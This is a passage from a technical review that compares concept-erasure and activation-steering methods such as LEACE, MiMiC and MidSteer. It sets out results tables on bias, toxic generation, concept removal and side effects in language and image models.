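Singh and colleagues made the first comparison in 2024, using the biographies from the earlier erasure experiments. They edited representations from three language models, then trained a new logistic regression to predict each person's profession. They applied LEACE to every representation, but applied translation by the mean difference and MiMiC, which also matches the covariances, only to those that a classifier labelled male. The table gives the typical gap between men and women in how often the logistic regression correctly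 predicted their profession.

| Edit | BERT | GPT-2 | Llama-2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.155 | 0.168 | 0.143 |
| LEACE | 0.137 | 0.093 | 0.133 |
| Translation | 0.141 | 0.094 | 0.139 |
| MiMiC | 0.093 | 0.070 | 0.085 |

LEACE and the translation had almost the same effect, as we might expect, since both are meant to give men and women the same average. Neither changed accuracy on professions by more than about one percentage point. MiMiC narrowed the gap further and lowered that accuracy by at most 1.6 points. It also broke up clusters of same-gender biographies. Afterwards, about 52% of a biography's 128 nearest neighbours shared its gender, which is the rate expected by chance in this dataset.

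A second experiment used tweets in African-American and Standard American English, represented by Llama-2-7B. A classifier had to predict whether each tweet was positive or negative. Singh and colleagues varied how closely dialect and sentiment went together, and their table of results covers only the two steering edits. When half of the African-American English tweets were positive, the translation reduced the gap between dialects from 0.064 to 0.047 and left accuracy at 84.5%. When 95% were positive, it reduced the gap from 0.193 to 0.069, but accuracy fell from 90.7% to 64.7%. (The paper's main text quotes somewhat different accuracies.)

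The loss occurs because dialect and sentiment are correlated in the data. Suppose that dialect shifts an activation by a vector d and positive sentiment shifts it by s. If 95% of tweets in one dialect are positive and 95% in the other are negative, the mean difference between dialects is d + 0.9s. The translation that removes this difference also removes most of the sentiment signal, so positive and negative tweets then differ on average by only (1 − 0.9²)s, or 19% of s. LEACE would have the same problem because it deletes the same mean difference.

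Both experiments used the edited representations only as input to a new classifier, so neither shows what a language model would write after the edit.

### Toxic generation

Singh and colleagues tested the edits on GPT-2 large. They fitted the edits to comments that people had labelled as toxic or harmless, then applied them to the model's last hidden state at every step of generation. The model continued 10,000 harmless prompts 25 times each, and a classifier scored the continuations for toxicity. In the table, maximum toxicity is the score of each prompt's most toxic continuation, averaged over prompts. The last two columns give the perplexity of the generated text under a larger model and the edited model's perplexity on Wikipedia articles.

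| Edit | Activations edited | Maximum toxicity | Judged toxic | Generated text | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.39 | 25% | 24.7 | 22.6 |
| Translation | nearer the toxic average | 0.33 | 16% | 28.0 | 22.7 |
| Translation | all | 0.28 | 11% | 32.4 | 23.7 |
| MiMiC | nearer the toxic average | 0.29 | 9% | 30.7 | 24.2 |
| MiMiC | all | 0.17 | 3% | 36.4 | 54.0 |

Translating every activation is an additive edit, so it leaves toxicity as easy to read from the representations as before. The selective translation brings the average toxic and harmless activations closer together, which erases part of the concept. Yet the additive edit reduced toxic output more, so a model can write less toxic text without losing the information that separates toxic from harmless text. The additive edit also moved more activations and made the generated text less fluent, so the two edits differ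 in strength as well as type.

Overall, none of these edits matched DExperts, the best existing method, which requires finetuning. DExperts reached a maximum toxicity of 0.21 with a perplexity of 27.2. MiMiC reached a lower maximum toxicity only when applied to every activation, which more than doubled the model's perplexity on Wikipedia.

Singh and colleagues argued that erasing toxicity might not reduce a model's toxic output, but they did not test LEACE on toxic generation.

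### From toxicity to helpfulness

The experiments in *MidSteer* come closer to testing it. They edited the output of every attention module in Llama-2-7B-chat (2023) and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct (2024) to replace toxicity with helpfulness. A classifier scored toxicity in continuations of toxic prompts, and a second model scored helpfulness. A third model rated from 0 to 10 how well answers about sarcasm, politeness, creativity and mathematics still addressed those subjects.

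The paper's "vanilla steering" baseline is an orthogonal projection that subtracts β times the measured amount of the concept, so β = 1 erases it and β = 2 gives a reflection. LEACE-Switch scales LEACE in the same way, while the MidSteer edit is designed to make the full replacement at β = 1. The paper doesn't test an additive edit.

| Edit | β | Toxicity, Llama | Toxicity, Qwen | Other subjects, Llama | Other subjects, Qwen |
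|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.371 | 0.265 | 8.5 | – |
| Orthogonal | 1 | 0.385 | 0.268 | 8.5 | 8.4 |
| LEACE | 1 | 0.374 | 0.275 | 8.5 | 8.4 |
| Orthogonal | 5 | 0.380 | 0.239 | 3.1 | 6.8 |
| LEACE-Switch | 5 | 0.346 | 0.244 | 8.5 | 8.4 |
| MidSteer | 5 | 0.281 | 0.256 | 8.5 | 8.4 |

At β = 1, where both projections should erase the concept, toxicity rose slightly for both projections in both models. This fits Singh and colleagues' argument, though the increases are too small to show that erasure makes a model more toxic. The scores also fluctuate. MidSteer's toxicity score for Llama went from 0.309 to 0.330 and then to 0.281 as β rose from 3 to 5.

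At β = 5, MidSteer reduced Llama's toxicity by about a quarter and LEACE-Switch reduced it by 7%. Orthogonal projection didn't reduce it at all, even though it damaged other subjects, as described earlier. It also cut the helpfulness score from 0.117 to 0.029, while the other two edits left helpfulness almost unchanged. Weaker settings didn't make orthogonal projection effective, since its lowest toxicity score for Llama at any strength was 0.368.

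MidSteer's advantage in reducing toxicity did not carry over from the older model to Qwen. On Qwen at β = 5, orthogonal projection had the lowest toxicity score and MidSteer the highest of the three. Orthogonal projection again did the most damage to helpfulness and other subjects, so LEACE's advantage in side effects appeared in both models.

The same β also produces edits of different strengths in different methods. At β = 5, orthogonal projection and LEACE-Switch reverse the original gap between the averages and make it four times as large. MidSteer subtracts the source concept's covariance just as strongly, but also adds five times the target's covariance. MidSteer may have reduced toxicity more in Llama simply because it steered more strongly towards helpfulness.

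### Erasing horses

Comparing edits that have about the same effect avoids much of this problem. *MidSteer* reports a separate erasure test in which models answered questions about horses and five other subjects, such as cows and legislators. A language model rated each answer's relevance to its subject from 0 to 10. The next table pairs editing strengths at which LEACE and orthogonal projection left similar amounts of horse content. Before editing, the ratings averaged about 8.6 for horses and 8.5 for the other subjects.

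| Model | Edit | β | Horses | Other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | LEACE | 3 | 0.2 | 4.0 |
| Llama-2-7B | Orthogonal | 4 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | LEACE | 3 | 0.6 | 8.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Orthogonal | 5 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | LEACE | 3 | 3.0 | 8.4 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Orthogonal | 4 | 2.9 | 4.6 |

In all three models, LEACE left much more of the other subjects intact than orthogonal projection did. In Qwen2.5-7B, LEACE removed nearly all the horse content with almost no damage to the other subjects, while orthogonal projection removed as much only by ruining nearly everything else. Both edits push activations along the mean difference, so the gap probably comes from how they measure how far to push. Orthogonal projection measures along the mean difference from the origin, which can give a large "horse" value for text that has nothing to do with horses.

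LEACE's advantage has limits. In Llama-2-7B, removing the horse content halved the ratings for other subjects, and at β = 4 almost no relevant text of any kind remained.

At β = 1, where the theory guarantees linear guardedness, Llama's rating for horses was 8.6 after orthogonal projection and 8.5 after LEACE, compared with 8.6 before. The edits changed only what the attention parts wrote to the residual stream. The word "horse" was still in the prompt, and the perceptrons could still write information about it. Making a concept unreadable in one part of a network can therefore leave the model's behaviour almost unchanged, and changing that behaviour takes strengths well beyond those needed for erasure.

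### Turning horses into motorcycles

In the image tests, which used SDXL, the reflection (β = 2), LEACE-Switch (β = 2) and MidSteer (β = 1) changed horses into motorcycles about equally well, which makes their side effects easier to compare. CLIP, a separate model, scored how closely each image matched a word. For prompts asking for a horse, the match with "motorcycle" rose from 49.1 to between 68.7 and 69.5.

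When the prompt already asked for a motorcycle, both the reflection and LEACE-Switch turned it into a horse. The reflection raised the match with "horse" from 51.8 to 68.3, whereas MidSteer barely changed it.

The better measuring direction mattered more for pictures of cows, which should not have changed. *MidSteer* measures the change with FID, a distance between two sets of images, and reports 42.7 for reflection, 25.2 for LEACE-Switch and 23.9 for MidSteer.

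MidSteer also has side effects at higher strengths. When it replaced chihuahuas with muffins in Llama-2-7B at β = 5, the relevance rating of answers about dogs fell from 9.7 to 3.7, and some of those answers mentioned muffins. The rating was 9.2 with LEACE-Switch and 7.3 with reflection. At β = 3, MidSteer still replaced most mentions of chihuahuas and barely affected answers about dogs. At β = 1, the value given by the theorem, it had no visible effect on the text.

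### Side effects on other abilities

An edit can damage much more than relevance to a handful of subjects. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 methods on Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B with a much wider set of measures, including knowledge, mathematics, social bias, truthfulness and refusal of harmful requests. Each method had to make the model express up to 500 concepts in answers to ordinary instructions. Most methods learned each concept from 72 pairs of texts, and the methods that edit a single place edited the residual stream at layer 20.

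For methods with an adjustable strength, Yang and colleagues tested a range of strengths and plotted how strongly the concept appeared against the average loss on eleven other measures. In general, the more strongly a method expressed the concept, the more damage it did on the other measures. Any steering method that expressed concepts more strongly than a written prompt also caused more damage on average. This average gives all eleven measures equal weight, so someone who cared mainly about one ability might rank the methods differently.

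The next table shows results for Gemma-2-2B on English instructions, with each adjustable method at the strength that gave its best overall score. All three measures range from 0 to 2. ReFT-r1 is the direction trained for both detection and steering, and PSR learns a direction and a gate that adjusts the strength for each token.

| Method | Concept gained | Relevance lost | Fluency lost |
|---|---|---|---|
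| Written prompt | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Mean difference | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.21 |
| PSR, one layer | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.38 |
| PSR, all layers | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.07 |

Adding the mean difference gave a third of the prompt's effect and made answers much less relevant and fluent. Linear artificial tomography and probe weights did even worse, improving the overall score by less than 0.1. When the instructions were in other languages, answers steered with the mean difference expressed the concept about as strongly as in English, but the losses in relevance and fluency more than doubled.

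Weak steering sometimes had the side effect of improving performance on other tasks, and reversing the vector removed or reversed the improvement. The effect of a general disturbance would not depend on the vector's sign, so the vectors probably contained something useful for those tasks as well as the intended concept.

Yang and colleagues did not include INLP, LEACE or plain directional ablation. A method scores on their target measure only by making a concept appear, so an edit that perfectly erased a concept would gain nothing on instructions whose normal answers don't mention it.

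### Small side effects from a small effect

*SwordBench*, by contrast, compares directions rather than ways of applying them. It removes concepts from the final representations of image models, using the same orthogonal projection from the origin for every direction.

One study removed 39 attributes, one at a time, from representations of face photographs and tested whether an existing classifier could still tell men from women. It tested only faces without the removed attribute, where an ideal edit would change nothing. With DINOv2 representations, projecting out the mean difference lowered accuracy by an average of 15.3 points, compared with 0.35 for logistic regression weights and 0.02 for support vector machine weights.

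Probe weights seem to do better in these results, perhaps because projecting them out removed little of the attribute and so did little damage. Projecting out a probe's weights usually leaves part of the concept behind, and *SwordBench* doesn't measure how much of each attribute was left in the faces.

In a second test, which measured removal directly, the researchers added watermarks to ordinary images, which made a classifier less accurate, then measured how much of the lost accuracy each projection restored. With representations from SigLIP, another image model, projecting out the mean difference restored 89% of the loss for one pair of classes and 81% for another. The support vector machine's direction restored 61% and 31%. Neither projection did much harm to the classification of images without a watermark. So the mean difference worked better when the concept was simply added to the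 image, but the support vector machine worked better when attributes tended to occur together.

The mean differences for separate facial attributes also pointed in similar directions. On average, an attribute's mean difference had a cosine of 0.82 with its closest neighbour, compared with 0.17 for the support vector machine. Removing one attribute therefore removed part of others, including some that the classifier probably used to recognise men. Using the origin as the reference point may have added to the damage, as it did in language models. Repeating the projection with the overall average as the reference point would have helped separate these explanations.

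### Strengths, layers and data

None of these studies tests activation addition, inference-time intervention, representation engineering, INLP and LEACE under one protocol. Results from separate papers aren't directly comparable, because the methods' usual settings differ too much.

The edits differ in size. Orthogonal projection along the mean difference, with the overall average as its reference point, moves activations by a root-mean-square distance of σ, their standard deviation along that direction. LEACE never needs a larger change than this. Inference-time intervention moved every edited head's output by 15σ. If it changed behaviour more than LEACE did, the difference in size alone could explain why.

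One way to make the doses comparable is to match the average squared change. Adding αδ then matches LEACE when

α = 1/√(δᵀΣ⁻¹δ).

In the two-dimensional example, this gives α ≈ 0.71. But the rest of the network may respond more to some changes than to others of the same size, so it is better to vary the strength of both edits. One can then compare their side effects at strengths where they have the same effect, as in the horse test, or their effects at strengths where they cause the same disturbance, as Sadeghi and Becker did for steering directions.

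The number of edited layers can matter as much as the choice of method. On Gemma-2-2B, using PSR at all layers instead of one raised its effect from 0.78 to 1.31 and cut the loss of fluency from 0.38 to 0.07. The comparison of reference points in Siu and colleagues' SteeringSafety benchmark is therefore hard to interpret.

LEACE would be at a disadvantage in some benchmarks because it needs more data than methods that use only a mean difference. The 144 texts per concept that Yang and colleagues used are enough for a rough estimate of a mean difference, but not of a covariance matrix with thousands of rows. *MidSteer* avoids this problem by estimating the covariance once per model from 50,000 general prompts, and its results for Llama-2-7B were stable with about 5,000. The two-class LEACE formula deletes δ with any invertible covariance matrix, including one estimated from other text, although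 the edit may no longer be the smallest possible.

A shared protocol would also need a task on which both kinds of edit can succeed. Inducing a concept favours addition, but addition cannot hide a concept from a new classifier. Reducing toxic output is a fairer test, because either pushing the model towards harmless text or removing toxicity could in principle achieve it. The protocol should also measure how well the model handles ordinary text and unrelated tasks, since orthogonal projection can remove a concept from a model's answers by making all of them unusable.
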